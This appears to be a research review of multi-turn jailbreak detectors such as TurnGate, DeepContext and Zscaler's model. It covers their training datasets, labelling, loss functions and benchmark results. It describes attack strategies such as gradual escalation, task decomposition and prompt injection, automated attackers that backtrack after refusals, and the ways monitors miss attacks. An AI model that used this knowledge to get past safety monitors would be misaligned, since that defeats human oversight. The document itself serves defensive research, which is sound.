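Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a dataset around the harm-enabling turn and trained a monitor called TurnGate on it. TurnGate reads each reply before the user does and either passes or blocks it. In their notation, a turn is one user message with its reply. Let xₜ be the conversation up to turn t, including the reply that the assistant model is about to send, and let g be the user's aim. Suff(xₜ, g) equals 1 if this text contains enough for a capable person to achieve g, and 0 otherwise. The label is

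t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1,

or infinity if no turn qualifies. Shen and colleagues call t* the closure turn. Only the labelling process uses g, which TurnGate never receives.

The label describes what the user has obtained rather than what the user wants, so the same user messages can lead to different closure turns. If the assistant model gives only general guidance, t* may be infinite, but a detailed answer to the same question may supply the last missing piece.

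Shen and colleagues created the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) with an automated attacker that searches a tree of possible conversations. At each step it proposes several next questions and sends them to GPT-5.2. A language-model judge then checks whether the answers so far are enough for the harmful aim. If they are, the branch ends and its depth becomes t*. If GPT-5.2 refuses or gives a useless answer, the attacker goes back to an earlier point and tries another branch. Each search yields one conversation (a rollout), and repeating the search for the same aim yields rollouts that reach it by different routes.

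Shen and colleagues took 200 harmful aims in chemistry and 200 in cybersecurity from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts. They ran 20 rollouts for each aim, which produced 8,000 harmful conversations. Each finished conversation contains only the successful path through the tree. In an ordinary chat, the transcript usually also includes the attacker's failed requests and the refusals. A detector trained on MTID has had little chance to learn from this evidence.

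The 8,000 harmless conversations are hard negatives. Shen and colleagues ran the same search program on 400 harmless aims that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, and the program stopped once the judge considered the question fully answered. Because the same program asks the questions in both classes and stops when the aim is met, a detector can't easily separate the classes by writing style or by an abrupt ending.

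A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the information was sufficient at t* and insufficient one turn earlier. Shen and colleagues describe this check only for the harmful conversations. The harmless ones are labelled by their starting aim, whatever the replies contain. In one example from the test set, a conversation that began from a request to define drug trafficking ends with a question about gaps in border enforcement. It is labelled harmless, so a GPT-5.2 monitor that blocked the last reply counts as wrong, though some human reviewers might also have blocked it.

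Shen and colleagues concede that t* also depends on the choice of judge and on what the attacker already knows. They call the labels empirical estimates.

### What turn labels changed

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in four ways. The first version learned from a single label per conversation. The second learned from a pass or block label at every turn, with equal weight on each example. The third gave more weight to turns where mistakes are more serious. The fourth, TurnGate, started from the third and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewards passing replies before t* and blocking at t*, and penalises early blocks, missed closures and any block in a harmless conversation.

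| Training | Harmless conversations passed in full | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per conversation | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| Turn labels, equal weights | 93.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Turn labels, weighted | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Weighted, then reinforcement learning (TurnGate) | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

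The version with one label per conversation blocked most attacks before the closure turn but also interrupted 39% of the harmless conversations. Both results are expected from a detector that has never learned when a conversation becomes dangerous.

Training on turn labels with equal weights led to the opposite error, missed attacks. A likely reason is that few examples are labelled "block". A four-turn attack provides three "pass" examples and one "block" example, while a harmless conversation of the same length provides four "pass" examples. Together they provide only one "block" example in eight, and the prefix just before it has almost the same text but the opposite label. Weighting the examples unequally halved the number of missed attacks.

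Shen and colleagues summarise each row in one number, the harmonic mean of the share of harmless conversations passed and a score for the attacks. They call this number F1, although it differs from the usual F1 of precision and recall. A block at t* earns 1 point, a miss earns 0, and an early block earns the blocking turn divided by t*, so blocking at turn 2 when t* is 4 earns 0.5. From top to bottom, the four versions score 0.568, 0.361, 0.610 and 0.699.

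Turn labels with equal weights did much worse than whole-conversation labels. Turn-level training did better only when it also accounted for the rarity and importance of the decisive turn. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that turn-level training always beats whole-conversation labels.

Reinforcement learning cut misses by about 20 percentage points. About 13 of those points became early blocks and only 7 became blocks at the right turn. The average credit for TurnGate's early blocks works out at 0.46, so the average early block came a little under halfway to closure. Stopping an attacker early does no damage, but blocking early may also interrupt a legitimate user whose conversation starts the same way.

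The experiments don't show how much TurnGate gains from reading the replies, because Shen and colleagues didn't train a version without them. They did prompt GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B to act as monitors without training them for the task. GPT-5.2 scored 0.516 when it received only the user's messages and 0.288 when it received the whole conversation with the pending reply. Qwen3-4B scored higher with the whole conversation and pending reply, at 0.330, than with only the user's messages, at 0.216. However, the researchers asked about the purpose of the whole sequence in one setup and about the current exchange in the other. That difference may explain more of the gap in scores than the replies do.

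TurnGate did less well against an automated attacker that could adapt to its blocks. The attacker succeeded on 26% of the test aims with one round of five attempts per aim, and on just under 68% with five rounds. Shen and colleagues kept all conversations from the same aim in the same part of the data, so the test aims were new to TurnGate. However, the test part has only about 60 harmful aims, so its roughly 1,200 harmful conversations provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated conversations would.

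Transfer to new subjects was limited. After training on chemistry alone, TurnGate missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. After training on cybersecurity alone, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks and interrupted 26.1% of the harmless chemistry conversations, compared with 11.8% and 2.6% after training on chemistry. Shen and colleagues call this degradation moderate, which seems too mild because misses more than doubled in both cases. TurnGate still had a higher summary score than the untrained monitors they tested.

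In live attacks with aims from other benchmarks, TurnGate reduced the attacker's success in 10 of 12 categories. Malware and hacking was one of the two categories without improvement, which is surprising because half the training data concerns cybersecurity. TurnGate also made attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro less successful, although its training conversations came from GPT-5.2. The gains were smaller against a different attack program.

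TurnGate rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so it is not a recurrent detector. But its labels would work equally well for a GRU, which scores every turn and can learn from a label on each one.

### Where the conversations come from

Conversations written by human attackers are the scarcest data. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a set of 537 conversations with 2,912 user prompts. Scale AI's experienced red teamers, who attack models to find weaknesses, wrote the prompts, with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt for most attack goals. For attempts on HarmBench, a list of harmful requests, a human reviewer and then GPT-4o checked each claimed success.

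MHJ contains only successful attacks, so it has no examples of failed attempts or harmless conversations for training a detector. About 8% of the successful HarmBench attempts needed only one message and so are not multi-turn. According to the release page, the licence excludes commercial use and the public version leaves out the assistant model's replies. Training a detector that reads replies would require generating new ones, and an attack that originally succeeded might fail with the new replies.

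Automated attackers produce far more conversations. *X-Teaming* (2025) introduced XGuard-Train, a dataset of 30,695 conversations built from 10,000 harmful aims, with two to five attack plans for each. Qwen-2.5-32B carried out the plans against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. When an attack succeeded, *X-Teaming* replaced the harmful replies with refusals, because the dataset was meant to train assistant models to refuse. Someone who trains a detector on the published conversations, labelled as successful jailbreaks, is therefore using examples that still contain the attempt in the user messages but no longer show that it succeeded.

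Red Queen consists of short automated attacks in which the user typically claims to be preventing harm. SafeDialBench covers seven attack strategies in two languages. Harmless examples often come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and from UltraChat, whose dialogues are synthetic. The figures for these four corpora come partly from samples that Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler used in their test set.

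| Corpus | Conversations | Source of the user's messages | Length | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 537 | People | 5.4 user messages on average | Successful attacks |
| XGuard-Train | 30,695 | Language model | 5.1 exchanges on average | Successful attacks, harmful replies replaced |
| MTID | 16,000 | Automated search | At least 2 exchanges | Harm-enabling turn, or none |
| Red Queen | 802 in the Zscaler sample | Automated attack | 5–7 messages, counting both sides | Attacks |
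| SafeDialBench | About 4,000 | Benchmark dialogues | 6–16 messages in the sample | Attacks |
| WildChat | 2,800 in the sample | Real users | 4–86 messages in the sample | Harmless |
| UltraChat | 2,937 in the sample | Synthetic | 4–14 messages in the sample | Harmless |

WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, and users sometimes attempt jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues treat their WildChat conversations as safe and describe no check for attacks among them.

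Ordinary chats also rarely resemble attacks, so developers add hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that do. *TRACE* takes 600 sensitive but acceptable requests and generates up to three earlier exchanges that gradually lead up to each. A detector that treats every gradual approach to a sensitive subject as an attack will misclassify these conversations. Yan and colleagues match their harmless conversations to the attacks by topic, so that a detector can't tell them apart by subject alone.

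### The training sets of DeepContext and Zscaler

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 sequences, of which about 20% are malicious. They name nine source datasets with 169,657 entries in total, or 39% of the training set. The other 61% is proprietary, so outsiders can't check its quality or how much it resembles the test data.

The largest named source is HH-RLHF, with 60,848 dialogues that people labelled for safety preferences or wrote to attack a model. XGuard-Train contributes 30,674 entries. Another 24,833 entries are attempts to plant commands in messages to an email assistant, and 17,289 come from a public attack exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON. The harmless material includes dialogues from film scripts and conversations about bookings and similar tasks.

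This variety may help the encoder more than the GRU. The set mixes single messages with multi-turn conversations, and a network can't learn from a single message what to remember from one turn to the next. Albrethsen and colleagues don't give the proportions. They also don't state what rule decides whether a sequence counts as malicious, or whether the network learns from a label at every turn or only at the end.

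Hu and colleagues publish more about their 98,626 conversations. The set is almost balanced, with 50,287 safe conversations and 48,339 jailbreaks in eight categories:

| Attack category | Conversations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Framing and disguise | 24,392 | The user gives a harmful request a legitimate or fictional setting |
| Escalating manipulation | 9,839 | Requests become more harmful over a short conversation |
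| Gradual escalation | 4,986 | A harmless conversation moves slowly towards a harmful request |
| Refusal persistence | 4,657 | The user rephrases a refused request until it works |
| Task decomposition | 2,095 | The user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions |
| Prompt injection and others | 1,214 | The user tries to override the model's instructions, among other methods |
| Sudden insertion | 903 | One harmful message appears late in a harmless conversation |
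| Context narrowing | 253 | The last message turns a harmless discussion into a harmful request |

Half the attacks fall under framing and disguise. Gradual escalation and task decomposition, the patterns that most need memory across many turns to detect, together make up 15%.

The safe part combines real and synthetic chats with hard negatives, which are harmless conversations structured like an attack, with features such as rising complexity, polite follow-ups or unusual length. Hu and colleagues included some with polite follow-ups in the test set because expressions of gratitude can look like the turns that follow a refusal in a jailbreak. Without such examples, a detector could learn to treat polite users as suspicious.

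Hu and colleagues define a training conversation as a jailbreak if any reply contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. They also say that they follow each source dataset's own definition, and that these definitions differ. The combined label may therefore mark successful jailbreaks in some conversations and attempts in others. Their model also drops the last reply before it scores a conversation, so if only that reply was harmful, the model has to infer from the earlier messages that the jailbreak succeeded.

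### Near-copies in training and test data

A detector can score well on a test conversation because it saw nearly the same one in training. Hu and colleagues remove a conversation from the test set if it matches a training conversation in any of five ways:

- the whole conversation is identical
- the two share an opening of at least two messages
- they share an ending of at least two messages
- the first user message is identical
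- the last user message is identical.

These rules catch more duplicates than comparing whole conversations would. Two attacks with the same final request count as duplicates even if everything before it differs. But the rules require exact matches, so they miss paraphrases and templates with one word changed.

*MultiBreak* (2026) compares meanings instead. It converts harmful requests from existing datasets into embeddings and treats two as duplicates if their similarity exceeds 0.7. Merging and deduplication reduced AdvBench, a widely used set, from 520 requests to 125, and the entire collection from about 7,000 to about 3,000. This threshold may also merge requests that differ in an important detail, but the size of the reduction suggests that exact matching misses many near-copies.

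Shen and colleagues avoid much of the overlap between training and test sets by splitting MTID by aim before generating any conversations. XGuard-Train would also need to be split by aim because it has about three conversations per aim. If a developer splits it at random, most test conversations will share an aim with a conversation in the training set.

DeepContext's test set includes 35 conversations from XGuard-Train. Albrethsen and colleagues say that they kept the test samples out of training, but this is hard to reconcile with the published counts. If XGuard-Train has 30,695 conversations and the training set includes 30,674 entries from it, only 21 are left for testing. The counts may refer to different releases. Even with no exact overlap, nearly all the aims in those 35 conversations would also appear in the training data.

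### Learning across turns

To train a GRU, a developer runs it over a conversation, compares its scores with the labels and computes how the error would change with each weight. This calculation, called backpropagation through time, works backwards from the last turn to the first through every update of the state. An early message affects the weights only to the extent that its influence on the state survives the later updates.

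That influence can fade quickly, because each update keeps only a share 1 − zₜ of the old state. If the error occurs at message 8 and the evidence was in message 1, the direct path runs through seven updates. It keeps 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, of the signal with the gate at 0.5, and 0.9⁷, or 48%, with the gate at 0.1. If the error occurs at message 40 instead, even a gate of 0.1 leaves only 1.6%. Another path runs through the candidate state, but it too becomes less reliable over many steps.

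Training pushes the network to keep its gates nearly closed only if some training conversations contain early evidence that matters much later. Labels at every turn help because the network can then learn from intermediate errors as well as the final one.

Imbalance between the classes is another difficulty. If 20% of the examples are malicious, a detector that calls everything harmless is right 80% of the time, and harmless examples dominate the average loss. Albrethsen and colleagues use focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples that the detector already gets right. If p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label, the loss is

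L = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p.

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. DeepContext uses γ = 2, which gives the following values:

| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Factor (1 − p)² | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.16 | 0.0817 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |

The example at 0.6 has about five times the loss of the example at 0.9 under cross-entropy, and about 78 times under focal loss. Training with focal loss therefore concentrates on uncertain and wrong predictions.

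Focal loss applies the same formula to both classes, so an easy attack loses as much weight as an easy harmless chat. It helps with class imbalance only because most of the easy examples are usually harmless.

Focal loss can magnify the effect of wrong labels. Suppose a developer copies the label "malicious" to an innocent opening message, and the detector gives that label a probability of 0.1. The cross-entropy loss on this message is about 22 times the loss on a message whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9, but with focal loss the ratio is about 1,770. Such examples push the detector to flag innocent openings, and the push gets stronger as the detector gets better at recognising them.

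Focal loss also changes what the score means. In the earlier example, where 30 of 100 identical openings came from attacks, cross-entropy was lowest at a score of 0.30, while focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.42. The score can still rank conversations, but an operator shouldn't interpret it as the probability of an attack and should set the threshold on separate data.

### Training settings and what has been compared

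Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext for a single pass over the data to stop the GRU from memorising the wording of known attacks. They used batches of 512 sequences, which gave about 854 weight updates. They also used dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training so that the network can't rely on any single one. The dropout rate is 0.5 in the recurrent part and 0.3 elsewhere.

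DeepContext's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is 0.00001. Such a low rate is common for adapting an encoder that already works, but a new GRU has to learn its task from the start. Hu and colleagues first train their new conversation module for two epochs (passes over the data) at 0.0001 while the encoder stays fixed. They then train both for four more epochs, with the encoder's rate at 0.000005 and the module's still at 0.0001. Their module therefore trains at ten times DeepContext's rate, for six epochs instead of one.

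It isn't clear which training recipe would suit a GRU better. Albrethsen and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary cross-entropy, another value of γ, more epochs or less dropout. Hu and colleagues say that training both parts together works better than keeping the encoder fixed, but they give no figures, and their published ablations change the architecture instead. Of the three systems, only TurnGate has published results comparing label types and weightings.

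### Synthetic attacks and the shortage of long conversations

XGuard-Train has 57 times as many conversations as MHJ, which largely explains why developers rely on synthetic attacks. An automated attacker can also vary the length, speed and subject of an attack in a controlled way. But its conversations may share patterns of wording and planning that human attacks don't have. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that TurnGate may have learned patterns in its simulated attacker's behavior, and TurnGate's smaller gains against another attack program are consistent with this.

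Hu and colleagues value external datasets because they contain attacks that someone actually tried, and they add their own synthetic conversations to fill gaps. However, Albrethsen and colleagues classify two external datasets, Red Queen and XGuard-Train, as automated rather than human. People wrote the attacks in MHJ, but they were professionals working from assigned aims under a time limit, and a real attacker may behave differently over several days.

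The gap is widest for long conversations. The longest attack in the Zscaler test set has 32 messages, counting both sides, and none of the attacks from external sources exceeds 26. Harmless conversations run to 102 messages, so every conversation in the set with more than 32 is harmless. A recurrent detector that reads the whole conversation could exploit this, but the Zscaler model can't do so fully because it reads only the last 24 messages. This cut-off can also make training labels wrong, because if the harmful exchange took place before the last 24 messages, the model learns from text that is labelled as a jailbreak but no longer contains one.

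Developers can lengthen an attack by surrounding it with harmless messages, as Hu and colleagues do for sudden insertion. However, the harmful message may stand out because it is unrelated to the conversation around it. A detector trained on such conversations might learn to recognise the change of subject, which a patient human attacker would not necessarily make.

Labelling long conversations properly also takes much more work. An annotator who judges every prefix afresh reads one message for the first label, two for the second and so on. That makes 36 readings for eight user messages and 1,830 for 60, not counting the replies. An annotator who remembers the earlier messages can avoid most of the rereading, but must then judge each prefix without letting later messages influence the label.

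## Benchmark comparisons with other guardrails

Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext and nine other systems on 1,010 conversations. DeepContext had the highest F1, at 0.84, and the next two systems each had 0.67. The researchers conclude that keeping a state across turns matters more than having a large model. The lead is too big to be chance, but the systems also differ in training data, purpose and the text they received, and any of these differences could explain the lead.

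### The test and its results

The 210 multi-turn jailbreaks come from six sources, with 35 from each. People wrote the attacks in two of them, MHJ and the DEF CON exercise. Automated attackers produced three more, Red Queen, XGuard-Train and Automated Multi-Turn Jailbreaks. The last source is a mixed collection of jailbreak prompts. The 800 harmless conversations come from four datasets, with 200 from each. These are LMSYS-Chat-1M (general chats), HH-RLHF, a tool-calling dataset and an instruction-following dataset. The jailbreaks have a median of 7 turns, compared with 4 for the harmless conversations, so a detector could score better by relying on length.

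Two of the rival systems (Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million weights, and a DeBERTa model trained to recognise prompt injection) are small classifiers. Three are guard models with 8 to 12 billion weights. GPT-5-nano is a general language model from OpenAI, which the researchers instructed to act as a judge. The other three are commercial services from Google, Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure).

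| System | F1 | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate (derived) | Mean turns to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 3.5% | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.0% | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 3.1% | 5.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 3.4% | 5.73 |
| DeBERTa prompt injection | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 9.8% | 5.27 |
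| Google Model Armor | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 4.56 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.8% | 3.12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 5.9% | 6.09 |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18.7% | 5.61 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.8% | 8.00 |

The false-positive rates are estimates from the published recall and precision. DeepContext's recall of 0.83 means it caught about 0.83 × 210 ≈ 174 jailbreaks. Its precision of 0.86 means it raised about 174 / 0.86 ≈ 202 flags, so about 28 were false alarms, or 28 / 800 = 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Because the published figures are rounded, 29 false alarms would also fit.

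DeepContext caught 174 of 210 attacks, a recall of 83% (95% Wilson confidence interval 77% to 87%). The DeBERTa model had the next highest recall, at 61% (54% to 67%), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The intervals assume that the attacks are independent, but attacks that share a template are not, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. A single source has too few attacks to give a precise estimate of recall. If DeepContext caught 29 of the 35 attacks from one source, the interval would run from 67% to 92%.

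F1 makes some of these systems look more useful than they are. Flagging every conversation would give an F1 of 0.34 on this test, almost as high as the AWS service's and well above Azure's. Comparing systems with similar false-positive rates is more informative. Granite Guardian and GPT-5-nano flagged about as many harmless conversations as DeepContext, but they caught about 119 and 115 jailbreaks, compared with DeepContext's 174. A more cautious threshold therefore can't explain their lower recall. It might partly explain Qwen3Guard's, since Qwen3Guard raised only half as many false alarms. The paper reports results at one threshold per system and gives no AUROC, so there isn't enough data to tell.

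The false alarms may also be unevenly distributed. Albrethsen and colleagues mention a few false alarms in complex conversations about calling software tools, where DeepContext seems to misclassify technical instructions as malicious code. If all 28 came from the 200 such conversations, the false-positive rate for them would be 14%, which is too high for a coding assistant.

### How early the alarm came

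On average, DeepContext first flagged the attacks it caught at turn 4.24. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to its hidden state, which they say lets the model react before the attacker openly asks for something harmful. The average can't confirm that, because they don't mark the turn at which each attack became harmful. Yan and colleagues instead report lead time, which is the number of turns from the alarm to the first openly harmful reply and is negative if the alarm comes after that reply. An alarm at turn 4 has a lead time of three turns if the harmful reply comes at turn 7, and minus one if it comes at turn 3.

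One published transcript from the DEF CON exercise shows an example of an early alarm. The user asks the assistant model what it has newly learned about a politician, and it replies that only an authorised party can change its knowledge. The user asks who that is, then asks "Who do you think I am?" DeepContext gives this question a score of 0.541 and blocks it. The user does not claim to be an administrator until the next message. The question is innocuous by itself, so the detector presumably used the earlier turns. But it blocked a user who had not yet asked for anything prohibited, and this counts as a success on the benchmark.

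The transcript also makes it unclear whether the detector uses only user messages as input. According to the method description, DeepContext encodes only user messages, but the transcript has a risk score next to every reply as well. The largest rise before the block, from 0.074 to 0.436, came with a reply. If the tested version used the replies as input, it had evidence that a detector limited to user messages would lack. It is also unclear whether the 4.24 turns include replies. If they do, the average alarm came around the third user message.

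### Full history or the last five turns

Albrethsen and colleagues gave the four language models either the whole conversation or only its last five turns:

| Model | F1, whole conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The second column matches the main results, so they evidently used five turns of history for these models. But in their discussion, the researchers compare DeepContext's 0.84 with the whole-conversation scores of Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, which makes DeepContext's lead look larger. The paper therefore reports two F1 scores for Granite Guardian. It also reports two latencies for that model, which may have a similar cause.

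The researchers attribute the drop to dilution, which would mean more missed attacks, but F1 also falls when false alarms increase. Llama Guard's drop from 0.51 to 0.42 could reflect about 23 more misses at the same precision, or about 74 more false alarms at the same recall. Publishing recall and precision for both settings would show which it was.

Evidence from other detectors is mixed. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tests GradSafe, a detector that computes how training on a text would change a language model's weights and compares that change with those from known unsafe prompts. Its AUROC for separating MHJ attacks from WildChat conversations was 0.81 with a one-turn window and fell steadily as the window grew to seven turns. The drop from one turn to three was 0.049 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.064). Scoring the whole history gave about the same result as scoring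 seven turns.

History had the opposite effect in Qiu and Li's test, which counted a conversation as flagged if any turn crossed the threshold. Given only the current user message, their detector flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of attacks. Given all user messages so far, it flagged 22.0% and missed 4.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 142 attacks and 82 harmless conversations, in which case history would have cut false alarms from 42 to 18.

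The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Qiu and Li's attacks use enciphered instructions, so the latest message may be meaningless without the key. Many MHJ attacks seem to include a message that looks suspicious by itself, and adding ordinary turns around it makes it harder to find. Pramod and colleagues' monitor also did better with the full history, but it used the history only as context for judging the agent's current action, which may have reduced dilution. These results show that adding text to a detector's input can worsen detection if the detector hasn't learned to use it. They don't show that a hidden state is better than a window, because none of the detectors has a hidden state.

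### A test with no history

DeepContext was also tested on JailbreakBench, a public set of single messages whose harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in theme. It caught every harmful request, with a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.98. Qwen3Guard had the next-highest F1 at 0.88, followed by Llama Guard at 0.86. Albrethsen and colleagues cite this result as support for the bypass that sends the current embedding straight to the classifier.

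The result also weakens the case that the hidden state explains DeepContext's multi-turn lead. With a single message, there are no earlier turns to remember, yet DeepContext beat the second-best system by 0.10 and Llama Prompt Guard, one of its closest rivals on the multi-turn test, by 0.39. Its encoder and training data must therefore give it an advantage that doesn't depend on memory. That advantage probably also helps on multi-turn jailbreaks, because many contain at least one revealing message.

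The other systems changed places between the two tests:

| System | F1, multi-turn test | F1, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.00 |

A likely reason is that the systems are built to detect different things. As their names suggest, the AWS and Azure services detect attempts to manipulate a model, such as commands to ignore its instructions, so they may pass a plain request for something harmful by design. Guard models such as Llama Guard classify content as harmful or harmless, so they may pass a manipulative message about a harmless subject. The multi-turn test counts both kinds of message as jailbreaks. DeepContext was trained on both kinds, so its definition of a jailbreak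 was closer to the benchmark's than those of the other systems.

### Did state beat scale?

Model size was a poor predictor of results on this test, even among systems without a state. Llama Prompt Guard, with 86 million parameters, beat Llama Guard, with 12 billion, by 0.16. Recurrence can't explain that gap, which is almost as large as DeepContext's lead over Llama Prompt Guard. This weakens the claim that state matters more than scale, because the main evidence for it is that DeepContext beat guard models many times its size.

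The test also did not include any very large models. Llama Guard is the largest system whose size is known, and GPT-5-nano is small by OpenAI's standards. GPT-5-nano's instructions were better suited to single messages. It was told to look for commands to ignore earlier instructions, unrestricted personas, disguised text and direct requests for illegal content. The instructions did not mention gradual escalation or splitting a task across turns, and they required a one-word verdict without any reasoning.

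A larger comparison by Hu and colleagues includes stronger models. They tested their own detector, which compares turn embeddings with a small Transformer, and several general language models on 14,038 conversations:

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three judgments | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.52 |
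| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.84 |
| Zscaler's trained detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |

The published F1 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.869, matches the average F1 over both classes, while the other rows give F1 for jailbreaks only. Calculating Claude's jailbreak F1 from its recall and precision increases the Zscaler detector's lead from the reported 0.07 to 0.10.

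The more capable Claude models caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. So a capable enough model can detect many multi-turn jailbreaks without any state or special training. The instructions may matter less than the GPT-5-nano example suggests. Llama 3.3 70B made three judgments, one of them specifically to check for known tactics, including gradual escalation, and the majority vote still missed 63% of the attacks.

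Zscaler's detector did best in its comparison, with only a few hundred million weights and no recurrence. Like DeepContext in its own comparison, it was the only system trained on conversations that the test's creators had collected for this task. Both results would be expected if training for the task matters more than how a detector stores the conversation. The two detectors' F1 scores aren't comparable because jailbreaks make up 42% of Zscaler's test and 21% of DeepContext's.

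### Training data and input format

Some of DeepContext's training data came from the same sources as its test data. XGuard-Train and DEF CON supplied 70 of the test's 210 jailbreaks, and HH-RLHF supplied 200 of its 800 harmless conversations. Even without shared samples, the detector could have learned each source's style and recurring subjects. If it caught all 70 jailbreaks from the shared sources, it caught 104 of the other 140, or 74%. That would still be a good result, but the other guardrails' recall on those 140 is unknown because Albrethsen and colleagues don't break the results down by source.

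The baselines were tested as supplied, without training on the same data. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter guard models on 779 conversations in different input formats. Qwen3Guard caught 54.9% of the attacks in SafeDialBench after training on full conversations, and 93.8% after training on bulleted lists of the user's messages. When the lists were numbered instead of bulleted, it caught only 33.6%.

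These results need caution because Kim reports no false-positive rate on SafeDialBench, where a model that flagged everything would score 100%. Three training runs on full conversations also had exactly the same recall, which is unusual and may mean that the fine-tuning changed little. Still, if the punctuation of a list can change recall by 60 points, Qwen3Guard's recall of 0.36 in the DeepContext comparison may reflect the format of its input as much as the model itself.

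The same experiments show that strong results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. A fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 given the bulleted list caught 98.0% of 102 MHJ attacks and flagged 1.1% of 93 harmless conversations, though in only one training run. On SafeDialBench, models trained in the same way caught an average of 24.1% of attacks. A developer who tested only on MHJ might have concluded that an ordinary guard model was enough, without recurrence.

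DeepContext's main result shows that one trained system did better than nine existing products on one mixed set of conversations. To show that recurrence caused the lead, Albrethsen and colleagues would need to test a version with the same encoder and training data but no GRU, which they don't report. An easier check would be to reset the hidden state to zero before every message and measure how many of the 174 attacks the detector still catches. To test the claim about scale, they would also have to fine-tune a large guard model on the same data.

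### Comparisons by other groups

Albrethsen and colleagues posted their paper on 18 February 2026, and no independent test of DeepContext seems to have appeared since. They offer a live demonstration but mention no public code or weights in the paper, and most of the training data is proprietary. Another group could therefore build a similar detector but couldn't reproduce DeepContext itself.

Later comparisons include other stateful detectors. *D-Judge* (2026) presents a defence that rewrites the assistant model's replies. Its baselines include Hu, Robey and Liu's neural barrier function and Kulkarni and Namer's Temporal Context Awareness, but not DeepContext.

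Li and colleagues compare SpecGuard with SafeDream, the only other detector in their table that keeps a state. On SafeDialBench, SpecGuard had an F1 of 0.96 and SafeDream 0.90, while the two stateless guardrail classifiers, R2-Guard and SelfDefend, had 0.70 and 0.72. The gap was similar on a second dataset. These results, from a different team and different test data, support the broader idea that tracking a conversation helps. But SpecGuard's state is a position in a set of hand-written rules, so its success is not evidence for a GRU in particular. Li and colleagues were also testing their own system.

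## Does the way of combining turns matter?

An ablation isolates the effect of how a detector combines turns better than a comparison of finished products, which may also differ in encoder, training data and input format. Researchers train several versions of one system that differ in a single component, test them on the same conversations and attribute the difference in errors to that component. Hu and colleagues did this with the Zscaler detector. None of their versions is recurrent, but the results show how much a detector can gain from relating turns to each other instead of averaging them.

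### How the Zscaler detector relates turns

The detector has two levels. The lower level is an encoder, multilingual E5-base, with 278 million weights. It reads each message separately, up to 256 tokens, with a marker in front that shows whether the user or the assistant model wrote it. It outputs a 768-number vector summarizing the message and another vector of the same length for each token.

The upper level is a small Transformer that takes the summary vectors of up to 24 messages in order. It adds two learned vectors to each summary vector, one for the message's position and one for its author. It also puts an extra vector at the front to collect evidence about the whole conversation.

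In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with information from all the others. Leaving out some details, the update for vector i is

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d).

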